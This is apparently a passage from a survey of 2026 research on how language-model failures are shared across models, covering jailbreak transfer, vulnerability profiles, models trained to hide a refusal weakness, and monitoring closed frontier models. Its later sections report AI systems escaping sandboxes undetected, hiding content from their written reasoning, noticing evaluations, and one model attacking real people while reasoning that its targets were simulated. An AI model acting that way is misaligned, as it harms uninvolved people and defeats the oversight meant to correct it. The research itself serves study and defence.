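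A short argument shows why the margin should matter. Suppose damage shifts the gap on a question by a random amount σξ, where σ grows with the damage and ξ has a fixed distribution. A question with margin m stays correct as long as m + σξ is above zero, so its survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. For a task with typical margin μ, the ability kept is then some function of μ/σ. But the exponential model says that −ln c equals n·h, with n depending only on the task and h only on the damage. A function of μ/σ splits into two such factors only if it is a power:

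(μ/σ)^(−β) = μ^(−β) · σ^β

The first factor is the fragility exponent and the second is the strength of the damage, up to a constant. If β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile.

The data roughly fit this. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the median estimate of β was 1.95. But the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so halving the margin would multiply fragility by 1.7 in one model and 8.4 in another. This analysis was exploratory and used data that the researchers had already seen.

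The margin explained a median of 63 percent of the variation in how fragile the tasks were. When Wang and Bagci removed the part of each model's profile that its margins predicted, the median correlation between models fell from 0.946 to 0.678. Removing the part predicted by intact accuracy lowered it only to 0.921. Confidence therefore explains much more of the shared order than difficulty does, but it leaves a substantial part unexplained.

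That remainder is weak evidence for shared mechanisms. The average margin over 300 questions is an imperfect measure of how robustly a model performs a task, so controlling for it leaves some of the effect behind. The tasks also differ in ways the margin doesn't capture, such as whether the answer is a letter, a number or a city, and those differences are the same in every model. Wang and Bagci did not look for a cause in the models' components, and they say that a mechanistic account needs internal measurements.

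Shared training data could also produce the agreement, even if the models have no component in common. Within a task, facts with rare answers failed first. The more often a country and its capital appeared together in a large open collection of training text, the longer the model's recall of the capital tended to survive damage (median correlation 0.42). Frequency barely mattered for codes that the model only had to find in the prompt (0.08). Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they are likely to be sure of many of the same facts.

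A tester can therefore make much of the forecast without damaging any model, because margins from the intact target gave an error only 10 to 14 percent higher than the borrowed profile did. Computing these margins requires the probabilities of the candidate answers, not just the model's replies. It also requires a question with one correct answer. A model can refuse a request or admit a mistake in many wordings, so a tester would need another way to measure how strongly the model favours such a behaviour.

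### Several problems in one prompt

Models can also fail without any damage to their weights. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, asked models to solve several independent problems in one prompt. The main experiment used only problems that the model had solved alone in all three attempts. Accuracy still dropped when the problems were combined. Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, lost about 7 percentage points when given ten graduate-level science questions in one prompt.

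The researchers explain this by a shrinking budget for reasoning. In the seven open models, the reasoning per problem fell roughly as a power of the number of problems:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

Here T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens the model uses on a problem when k problems share the prompt. The median value of m was −0.54, so with ten problems each one gets about 29 percent of its usual reasoning tokens. Suppose one problem normally takes 10,000 tokens and needs at least 4,000, while another takes 1,000 and needs 200. They would get about 2,900 and 290, so the model would fail the first and still solve the second. In the experiments, problems with long solutions did lose the most accuracy. Cutting off the model's reasoning early on single problems produced the same pattern, with larger losses.

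Each model tended to fail on the same problems whether the prompt held three problems or twenty, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between different models averaged only 0.24, though it was 0.56 for models with the same training recipe. Li's team corrected these figures for measurement noise, so a shortage of trials is unlikely to explain the gap.

This can be consistent with Wang and Bagci's finding because the two studies use the word "task" differently. Li's team uses it for a single problem, while Wang and Bagci use it for a set of 300 questions. Two models could both do worse on science than on trivia and still fail on different science questions.

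The accuracies that Li and colleagues report for whole datasets support this explanation. Ranking seven datasets by how many points each model lost when six problems shared a prompt gives an average rank correlation of 0.82 between pairs of models. This covers six of the open models and leaves out the seventh, which often broke the answer format on one dataset. The graduate-level science questions caused the largest or second-largest loss in all six, while accuracy rose slightly on the two datasets that need little reasoning. The correlation depends heavily on that contrast between hard and easy datasets, and five of the six models build on Qwen. Still, it suggests that the weak agreement comes largely from looking at single problems.

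Whether model families lose the same abilities first probably also depends on the cause of failure. Random damage disturbs every computation, so a model loses its least secure answers first. Putting problems together changes how much the model reasons, a habit it acquires in training. Across three successive training stages of one OLMo model, reasoning shrank at similar rates, but after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model lost much less accuracy for the same reduction. A profile that depends on such habits should transfer best between models trained with the same recipe, as Li's correlations suggest. Selecting problems that the model reliably solved when given individually may further lower the agreement between models, because it removes many of the problems with the least secure answers.

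Given these two results, an open model may help a safety tester choose which broad category of behaviour to test hardest in another developer's model, but it predicts poorly which particular prompts will fail.

### A shared description without a shared mechanism

The margin also predicts failures when a question is reworded. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and rewrote them in six ways, most of which were supposed to keep the meaning. About 8 percent of the rewrites made Qwen3-32B answer wrongly, and 7 percent made Gemma 4 31B answer wrongly. The margin on the original question alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.869 in Qwen and 0.787 in Gemma.

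Adding two internal measurements raised AUROC to 0.953 and 0.910. The first was how far the rewrite moved the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the second was how much that shift grew over the next few layers. A score fitted on Qwen reached 0.900 on Gemma, and one fitted on Gemma reached 0.943 on Qwen, without being refitted on labels for the target model's failures. But the useful layers were at different relative depths in the two models, and Hu's team had used Gemma's own failures to choose its layers. On a second set of questions, the margin alone beat the original three-part score in Qwen (0.956 against 0.926), though only 15 rewrites failed there.

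The same description therefore fits both models. But as in Li's study, the rank correlation between the models on individual questions was only moderate, at 0.44 across the 378 questions that both had answered correctly.

Hu and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside Qwen. For each failed rewrite, they took the difference between one layer's attention output on the original question and on the rewrite, and added it back. This repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random changes of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts, and differences taken from other questions with the same answer letter repaired 10 in 148 attempts. So the repair depended on information about the particular question.

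Whether a rewrite failed also depended on the order of the answer options. The researchers repeated the test with the options in four different orders and calculated a new correction for each. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. If each rewrite pushed the model in one fixed harmful direction, it should have kept failing when the order changed.

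Hu's team therefore distinguishes a description that holds in several models from evidence that those models share a circuit. The same distinction applies to Wang and Bagci's exponents. Two families can have almost identical exponents because they give the same answers with similar confidence, even if no head or neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. A tester can use the exponents to decide which abilities to check after compression, but a developer who wants to repair or monitor one of those abilities still has to find its mechanism in the model itself.

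## Are failures of safety behaviour shared across models?

The abilities that Wang and Bagci ranked were all tested with questions that have correct answers, such as a sum or the name of a capital. Refusal of harmful requests varies more between models, because each developer decides what its models should refuse and how to train them to do it. Testers usually probe refusal with jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

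A prompt-level vulnerability profile records how often each of a fixed set of jailbreaks works on a model. Anyone who can use the model can make one without interpretability. A task-level vulnerability profile for safety would show which safety behaviours, such as refusing to help with weapons or admitting uncertainty, depend on fragile mechanisms. To make one, a researcher would need white-box access to find the mechanism behind each behaviour, weaken it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Nearly all the evidence on shared safety failures concerns observed failures rather than the mechanisms behind them.

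### 150 models with the same safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a prompt-level profile changes when a developer trains the same kind of model again. The study began with DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes (collections of training text that differ in source and filtering). For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion weights that differ only in the seed for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

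Chang's team gave each of these 75 models the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. They post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

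With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected each correlation r for this noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To estimate each reliability, the team correlated the profile from half of a model's responses with the profile from the other half, then adjusted the result for the full number of responses. If two profiles correlate at 0.78 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.82.

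| What differs between the two models | Correlation of profiles | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Success of the top tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A jailbreak is reliable if it works on a model at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model as a share of their success rate on the first.

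A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The team also tested one recipe at smaller sizes, where a new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by about 0.2 in models with 150 million and 300 million weights. Randomness in pretraining therefore affects which jailbreaks work on one of these models more than the training text does.

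Reusing the same seed would not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. After post-training, the weaknesses of models from the original run and the two reruns had an average correlation of only 0.844. Small differences in how the chips did arithmetic had probably grown during training.

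A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers compared one model from each of the 75 runs with a second set of models from the same runs, and the closest profile always came from the same run. With a random set of 50 prompts, the match was still correct 98 percent of the time.

The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49 percent of the variance in average vulnerability, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe runs from 12 to 70 percent. But they suggest that a corpus can make a model more vulnerable overall while chance still plays a large part in which prompts break it.

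The classifier often labelled refusals as compliance. It put average vulnerability at 53 percent, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to about 28 percent. These errors could exaggerate agreement between models that write nearly identical responses. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs. The difference in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the classifier, though the interval for the human figure was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

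### A shared pattern with a different winner

Some of the prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that a tester can wrap around any request. Chang and colleagues found that the same template was most effective against both models in 67 percent of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in 27 percent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

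An invented example with five templates shows how the correlation can be about 0.8 even though the winner changes in nearly three-quarters of pairs.

| Template (invented) | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 76% |
| Q | 78% | 82% |
| R | 50% | 45% |
| S | 30% | 35% |
| T | 10% | 12% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99, yet the best template is P for model A and Q for model B. The correlation comes mostly from the large gaps between strong and weak templates, but a difference of only a few points determines which template ranks first. With 91 templates, more of them could rank first. A template picked at random would match the other model's best only about 1 percent of the time, so a 27 percent match rate still reflects a good deal of agreement.

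Near ties explain only some of the reversals. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3 percent of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 2.2 percent after a new post-training seed. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9 percent of the time. A tester who ranks attacks on one model could therefore get a different ranking on a retrained version, and would see no sign of this in the original results.

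For each model, the researchers also estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects to isolate how well particular templates worked with particular requests. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models on these prompts by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the correlation after subtraction was at most about 0.48 for models from different runs. Much of the agreement between runs therefore comes from similar rankings of which templates are strong and which requests are hard to refuse.

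That shared order may help explain why these profiles agree much better than the lists of failed problems that Li and colleagues compared. A strong template raises the success of every prompt that contains it, in every model, whereas Li's problems had little in common. Chang's models may also agree because they all learned to refuse from the same examples.

When testers reuse attack prompts on a model from a new run, the top tenth of prompts is more reliable than the single best one. Those 322 prompts worked about 93 percent as often on the new model, whereas the best prompt often fails to carry over.

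These figures come from 150 models that had the same architecture and post-training procedure, and none had more than 1 billion weights. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with other public data for one recipe, the effect of a new pretraining seed barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). But developers also differ in their architectures, the rest of their post-training and what they want a model to refuse. The correlation of 0.779 between data recipes is therefore probably higher than the agreement between two companies' models would be, although the study cannot show by how much.

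### Maps of failure in five commercial models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt et al., 2026) compares larger models from several developers. It sorts prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of how a prompt frames its request. An automated search then tries to fill each cell with the prompt that draws the most harmful response, which two judge models score from 0 to 1. For each pair of models, the paper divides the number of cells filled for both by the number filled for at least one.

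Across pairs of five models, this overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and most pairs were close to 0.55. Two models that each filled 150 cells would have an overlap of 0.55 if they shared 106 of them. Two random sets of 150 cells would have an overlap of about 0.14.

Overlap was not higher between models from the same developer. The three Anthropic pairs averaged 0.51, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.57. The lowest overlap was between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5, both from Anthropic, and the highest was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

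However, a filled cell is not always a failure. In the paper's main experiment, GPT-5-Mini filled 452 cells but never scored above 0.5, the threshold for a failure, while Llama-3-8B filled 394 cells and exceeded the threshold in 370. In a grid of 625 cells, two sets of that size must share at least 221, so their overlap would be at least 0.35 even though the two models have no failures in common.

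The searches on the five models were also short, at 3,000 queries each, and on average they filled only 19 to 28 percent of the grid. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share filled had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three runs. Two searches of the same model might therefore produce quite different maps, and the overlap between those maps would be the right baseline for a figure such as 0.55. The paper also lists 28 cells in which all five models failed, but its counts leave 136 of the 625 cells unaccounted for. The maps are weak evidence that models from different developers share some weak regions, and they cannot show how many.

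### Why jailbreaks transfer between some models

A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, linked transfer to how similarly two models represent harmless text. They tested 33 attacks on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights.

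An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the design in detail. The researchers applied each attack to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled 10 responses per prompt from every model. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful each response was. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model, and it succeeded on the target if any of its 10 responses there scored at least 0.5. For each pair of models, AUROC measured how well strength on the source separated prompts that succeeded on the target from those that failed.

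To measure similarity, the researchers recorded both models' activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is

m = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the sets of all neighbour pairs in the two models. If every prompt had 50 of its 100 neighbours in common, m would be 50/150, or 0.33. Like the anchor distances that Bakker and Louizos used, this measure does not depend on the models' coordinates. Because it uses only harmless prompts, it should also be largely independent of how the models learned to refuse.

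Strength on the source model predicted success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, so high similarity is a good reason to expect shared failures. Low similarity does not rule them out, because some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer.

Similar models may also share a history that explains both their similarity and their common weaknesses. The earlier version reports a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of its models are that large, and three of those are successive versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama. Chang found that models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, which strengthens this concern.

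A further experiment provides better evidence that similarity itself matters. The researchers took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's harmless answers. The paired models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often.

Attacks written in ordinary language transferred far more often than those that used ciphers, which seem to exploit quirks of particular models. Two model families might therefore share vulnerabilities to one class of attack but not another, and a single correlation over a mixed set of prompts would hide this difference.

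*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks made directly on a language model's activations succeeded on that model but did not transfer to others. This is expected because separately trained models can take the same text as input but represent it in unrelated coordinates.

### Predicting how often a model will fail

If models share their failures, a tester should be able to predict a new model's weaknesses from those of older models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests this on 79 models from 24 providers, including closed models accessible only through an ordinary interface.

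Helm's team sent every model the same prompts and used a text-embedding model to turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning. Models with similar responses ended up close together on an eight-dimensional map. The team then used a new model's position on this map to predict its overall failure rate on 2,622 prompts.

The main test was whether the method could identify the most susceptible quarter of models. The researchers measured this by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guesses would score about 0.25. With 50 prompts, about 2 percent of the full set, predictions from a new model's map position alone scored 0.87. Adding the share of those prompts that had worked on the new model raised the score to 0.94.

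Most of that performance came from the direct test. With 50 prompts, the combined method gave 84 percent of its weight to the count of successful attacks. Adding the map to the count reduced the average error in the predicted failure rate by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Comparison with other models is therefore useful mainly when a tester can send very few prompts.

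The method also predicts how often a model will fail, not which prompts will make it fail. Maps built from responses to harmless prompts were about as accurate as maps built from a typical category of attack. Helm and colleagues take this to mean the map captures a model's general posture rather than its weakness to particular categories. The difference between how often a model fails and which prompts succeed matters because the two had different causes in Chang's study.

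A model's overall failure rate can also change with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In a second experiment, Helm's team gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and its failure rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent. A profile measured under one system prompt could therefore mislead someone testing the same model under another.

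Helm and colleagues also found that similar behaviour was a better guide than a shared provider for choosing a defence for a new model. The defence was an example of a refusal placed before each prompt. One tuned on the model with the most similar responses lowered the failure rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one tuned on another model from the same provider. Those responses were scored by searching for refusal phrases. When a language model scored them instead, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

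### The missing ranking of safety mechanisms

None of these experiments shows which safety behaviours depend on fragile mechanisms. A literature search found no study that weakens the mechanisms behind several safety behaviours, ranks the behaviours by how much they lose, and compares the rankings across model families. Dhoka and colleagues came close by testing six abilities, including refusal, after removing layers. Refusal's rank varied between families, but removing layers damaged the model in general rather than a specific safety mechanism, and refusal is only one safety behaviour.

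*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) covers many more models but again only one behaviour. The researchers weakened the mechanism for refusing cybercrime requests in 24 models and measured how far refusals fell. The drop depended more on the individual model than on its size. It ranged from 1 to 39 percentage points within the Qwen family, while Phi models were consistently susceptible and Mistral models consistently resistant.

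A small loss can have causes other than a robust safety mechanism. According to the paper, a model may represent the subject too crudely for the intervention to work. A model that rarely refuses, like Mistral-7B in Armstrong's experiment, also has few refusals to lose. Dividing each loss by the model's original rate would help, as with the task losses in Anand's study.

How a developer trains a model may matter as much as the model's family. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) weakened refusal in ten models and found that safety was most fragile when it came from refusal training alone. Models were partly robust when the developers had also filtered, rephrased and tagged the pretraining data. The study compares training methods rather than behaviours, but its results suggest that two families with different training could have different fragile points.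 The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats experiments on refusal directions as causal evidence within the families tested, not as evidence that all models share a representation.

Several kinds of failure might also depend on the same mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how different types of jailbreak shift activations in four models. Within each model, most shifts pointed in related directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6. If weakening a single mechanism made all of these attacks more effective, a profile that listed each attack type as a separate weakness would count the same weakness several times.

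Chang and colleagues looked for a link between observed failures and the refusal mechanism in twelve of their models. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised average compliance with plainly harmful requests from 26 to 94 percent. Directions from different pretraining runs were almost at right angles to each other, but after a learned rotation, a direction from one run usually removed refusals in another.

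The researchers then tested whether the same direction explained why two runs fail on different prompts. For each prompt, they compared how far each model's activation extended along its own refusal direction. The model whose activation extended further should refuse the prompt more often. The difference in activations correlated with the difference in refusals at 0.31 in the layer they had chosen in advance. In a later layer, which they picked using the first twelve models and then tested on new ones, the correlation was 0.58. The refusal direction therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the variation in which prompts cause one run to fail but not the other.

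Anand and colleagues reported that models seemed to use different heads but tended to fail on the same tasks. Chang found nearly the reverse in models whose refusal directions correspond after a rotation. Those models fail on noticeably different prompts, so a shared mechanism does not guarantee shared failures.

### Equal refusals, unequal robustness

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, provide the strongest argument that a record of refusals is not enough to show that a model is safe. They took three small open models and trained a copy of each to keep refusing in normal use, but to comply much more readily than an ordinary model when the researchers added a small fixed vector to the activations at one middle layer.

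The researchers then ran the same tests on the originals and the copies. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with, except in the last row, which gives the number of training steps.

| Test (original → altered copy) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | 7% → 0% | 0% → 33% | 20% → 27% |
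| Targeted change to activations | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Random change of the same size | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

On direct requests, the altered copies appeared at least as safe as the originals. The targeted change revealed the difference between them, even though the procedure used to find that change was not given the vector the team had used in training. Random changes had little effect, so the copies were not simply unstable. The copies also became unsafe after fewer steps of harmful fine-tuning than the originals, even when the fine-tuning data was not used to build them.

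White-box access did not help when the auditor only read activations. Jiang's team trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the altered copy. Its AUROC was almost exactly 1 on both. The probe read activations from the response, where the copy's refusals looked like the original's. The copy differed from the original at the last token of the prompt, where its middle-layer activations were nearly identical to those of an openly harmful model. To find this difference, the researchers needed the harmful model for comparison, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't have.

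But the behavioural tests were small. The fixed set contained only 15 jailbreaks, and the altered Llama model failed on five of them while the original failed on none, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). A search for new jailbreaks against each Llama model succeeded on 52 percent of 25 requests for the altered copy and 16 percent for the original. In that family at least, behavioural testing partly revealed the hidden weakness. A profile as detailed as Chang's, with thousands of prompts and 20 responses to each, might have revealed it too. The experiment shows that refusal rates and a short list of jailbreaks can miss a fragile mechanism, but it did not test a full prompt-level profile.

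Jiang and colleagues also propose a measure that could help fill the gap in the literature. Their Latent Vulnerability Score is the amount of safety a model loses for a given amount of internal disturbance:

LVS = max(S − S′, 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

Here S and S′ are the harmlessness scores of the response before and after the disturbance, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the disturbance. If a disturbance with a logarithmic term of 3 lowers the score from 5 to 2, the LVS is about 1. At the layer where the team had trained the weakness, the altered copies had an LVS 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

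The score depends on the scale of a model's activations, so it cannot show whether refusal is more fragile in a Llama model than in a Gemma model. It could be more useful for comparing behaviours within each model. A researcher could disturb the same layer by the same amount while the model refuses a dangerous request, admits uncertainty or resists pressure to change a correct answer, then rank the behaviours by how much each one degrades. This would require safety scores that are comparable between behaviours. It would also require several training runs per family, because Chang's results show how easily the peculiarities of one run could be mistaken for a family trait.

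It is unclear how often such hidden fragility arises without anyone building it in. Jiang's team applied a similar audit to four released, safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a significant effect. Pushing its activations against its own refusal direction made it comply with 16 of 60 harmful requests, compared with 8 for a random push of the same size.

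## What can be used to monitor a closed frontier model?

Jiang and colleagues exposed the hidden weakness in their altered models by changing activations at a middle layer. With a closed model, only the developer can do that, unless it gives someone else access. Customers, independent testers and regulators usually have the model's replies, a record of its actions and sometimes its written reasoning. They need tools that work on this material alone, which is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

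### Less reasoning in the text

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that, in practice, one AI model typically reviews another's actions and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes while it works.

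Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The main figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no data on how often models do this without being told to.

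In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, reached 32 percent. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs, and the 45 percent figure excludes those refusals. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs there. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos with the safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

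In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over what is written in one. The team calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same forecast to reporters in September (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

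Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But when a model can do more without writing its reasoning down, outsiders have to rely more on its actions, which are weaker evidence, because they can't see its activations.

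### What each level of access allows

Ablating a head, fitting a learned map and comparing examples with anchors all require the target model's activations, so none of them works through an ordinary interface.

| Tool | Developer | Evaluator with supervised access | Outsider with inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or neurons found by their role | Can find, ablate and monitor them | Can find them, and ablate them if allowed to change activations | Cannot use |
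| Direction or probe carried by a learned map | Can fit the map and run the tool on all traffic | Can fit the map and test the tool on chosen prompts | Cannot use |
| Anchored probe | Can run it on all traffic | Can run it on chosen prompts | Cannot use |
| The target's own task-level profile | Can damage the model and measure it | Needs permission to damage a copy | Cannot measure |
| Task-level profile from open models | Can use | Can use | Can use, with questions that have known answers |
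| Prompt-level profile | Can measure | Can measure | Can measure |

An evaluator who can read a model's activations but not change them can run probes. However, probes on Jiang's altered copies did not detect the weakness that a targeted change to the activations revealed, so such an evaluator could have approved those copies.

Evaluators can also use white-box access to look for goals that a model conceals. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight might change. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor wrote that testers can usually find hidden goals deliberately built into a model, provided the model is aware of them. The methods include white-box techniques and prefill attacks, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply. Taylor warned that conditions may be easier now than they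 will be in the future.

A visiting evaluator can test a monitor but can't operate it, because running it requires the activations from every conversation it checks. Duan found that fine-tuning often degrades a probe, so the evaluator would also need to return to retest the probe after each substantial update to the model.

The developer could keep the model's raw activations private during such a test. For example, the evaluator could supply an anchored probe and test prompts, and the developer could return only the angles to the anchors. With 300 anchors, that would be 300 numbers per prompt. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, the angles don't reveal how wide the model is. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the test on the same model it offers to customers.

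### Testing through an ordinary interface

An outsider can't damage a closed model to see which abilities fail, but can use a task-level vulnerability profile from open models. The tester would damage open models from several families and rank their abilities by how early they fail. The tester would then keep the parts of the ranking that are consistent across families, and focus testing of the closed model on the abilities that failed first.

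The tester could also use the profile to interpret a change in the model. The tester records the model's scores on a few calibration tasks at release, repeats the tasks later, and uses any drop to forecast losses on other tasks, as Wang and Bagci did for compressed models. This requires only the model's replies and the correct answers. But sampling noise limits how small a change the tester can detect. If the model scores 85 percent on a task and each test uses 300 new questions, two scores from an unchanged model will differ by more than about 6 percentage points one time in 20. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes 1,200 questions per test, although reusing the same questions would also reduce the noise.

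Frontier models probably answer the easier calibration questions correctly and with a wide margin, so mild damage could leave those scores unchanged while harder abilities decline. Harder questions would solve this only if the open models could answer them too, since researchers can't measure the decline of an ability that a model never had. The largest model in Wang and Bagci's study had 32 billion weights, so there is no direct evidence that the shared order holds at frontier scale.

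A second gap is long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools. The shared order already missed its pass mark on written mathematics, coding and other long answers. An agent may work for hours, and one early mistake can change everything that follows, so scores on short questions may be poor predictors of which part of a long task will fail.

Researchers have not yet produced a ranking for safety behaviours that a tester could borrow. The tester could instead try jailbreaks that worked on open models, or use Helm's method to predict the closed model's overall failure rate from its responses. Neither approach shows which safety mechanism is fragile. The results may also describe only how the model behaves under test. 凤凰网 reported that in 96 percent of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

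The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. It might quantize the weights, fine-tune them, rewrite the system prompt or send some requests to a different model. An outsider would see only that scores had changed, and a profile built from random damage or pruning may not apply to whatever caused the change. Wang and Bagci's shared order did not hold under GPTQ quantization, and Helm's team found that a new system prompt alone can greatly change how often a model fails.

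*Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls for independently verified reports on the opaque serial depth of both released models and internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is roughly how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything readable. Verifiers could rely on interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers, so they would not need to see the architecture. The reports would give outsiders some information about undisclosed architectures and warn them about one cause of falling monitorability, but would not alert a customer to an ordinary update.

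Investigators without a usable profile can learn a good deal by recreating an incident. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, which appears to describe the same incident, reports that standard security monitoring caught it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated versions of the test and read its reasoning.

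Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other providers. An outside team could find this shared failure without seeing any activations. But text-based monitoring can mislead, because a reviewer who accepted the model's stated reasons would have misjudged what it was doing.

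### Using an open model as a reader

An outsider can still run a probe by giving the closed model's transcript to an open model. A classifier trained on labelled transcripts then takes the open model's activations as input. The method works with any provider and could catch patterns that a person, or a model prompted to review the transcript, would overlook.

However, it reads only the text. Let Z be a fact about the closed model's computation, such as whether it failed a task on purpose. Let T be the transcript and g(T) the open model's activations after reading it. Information theory gives

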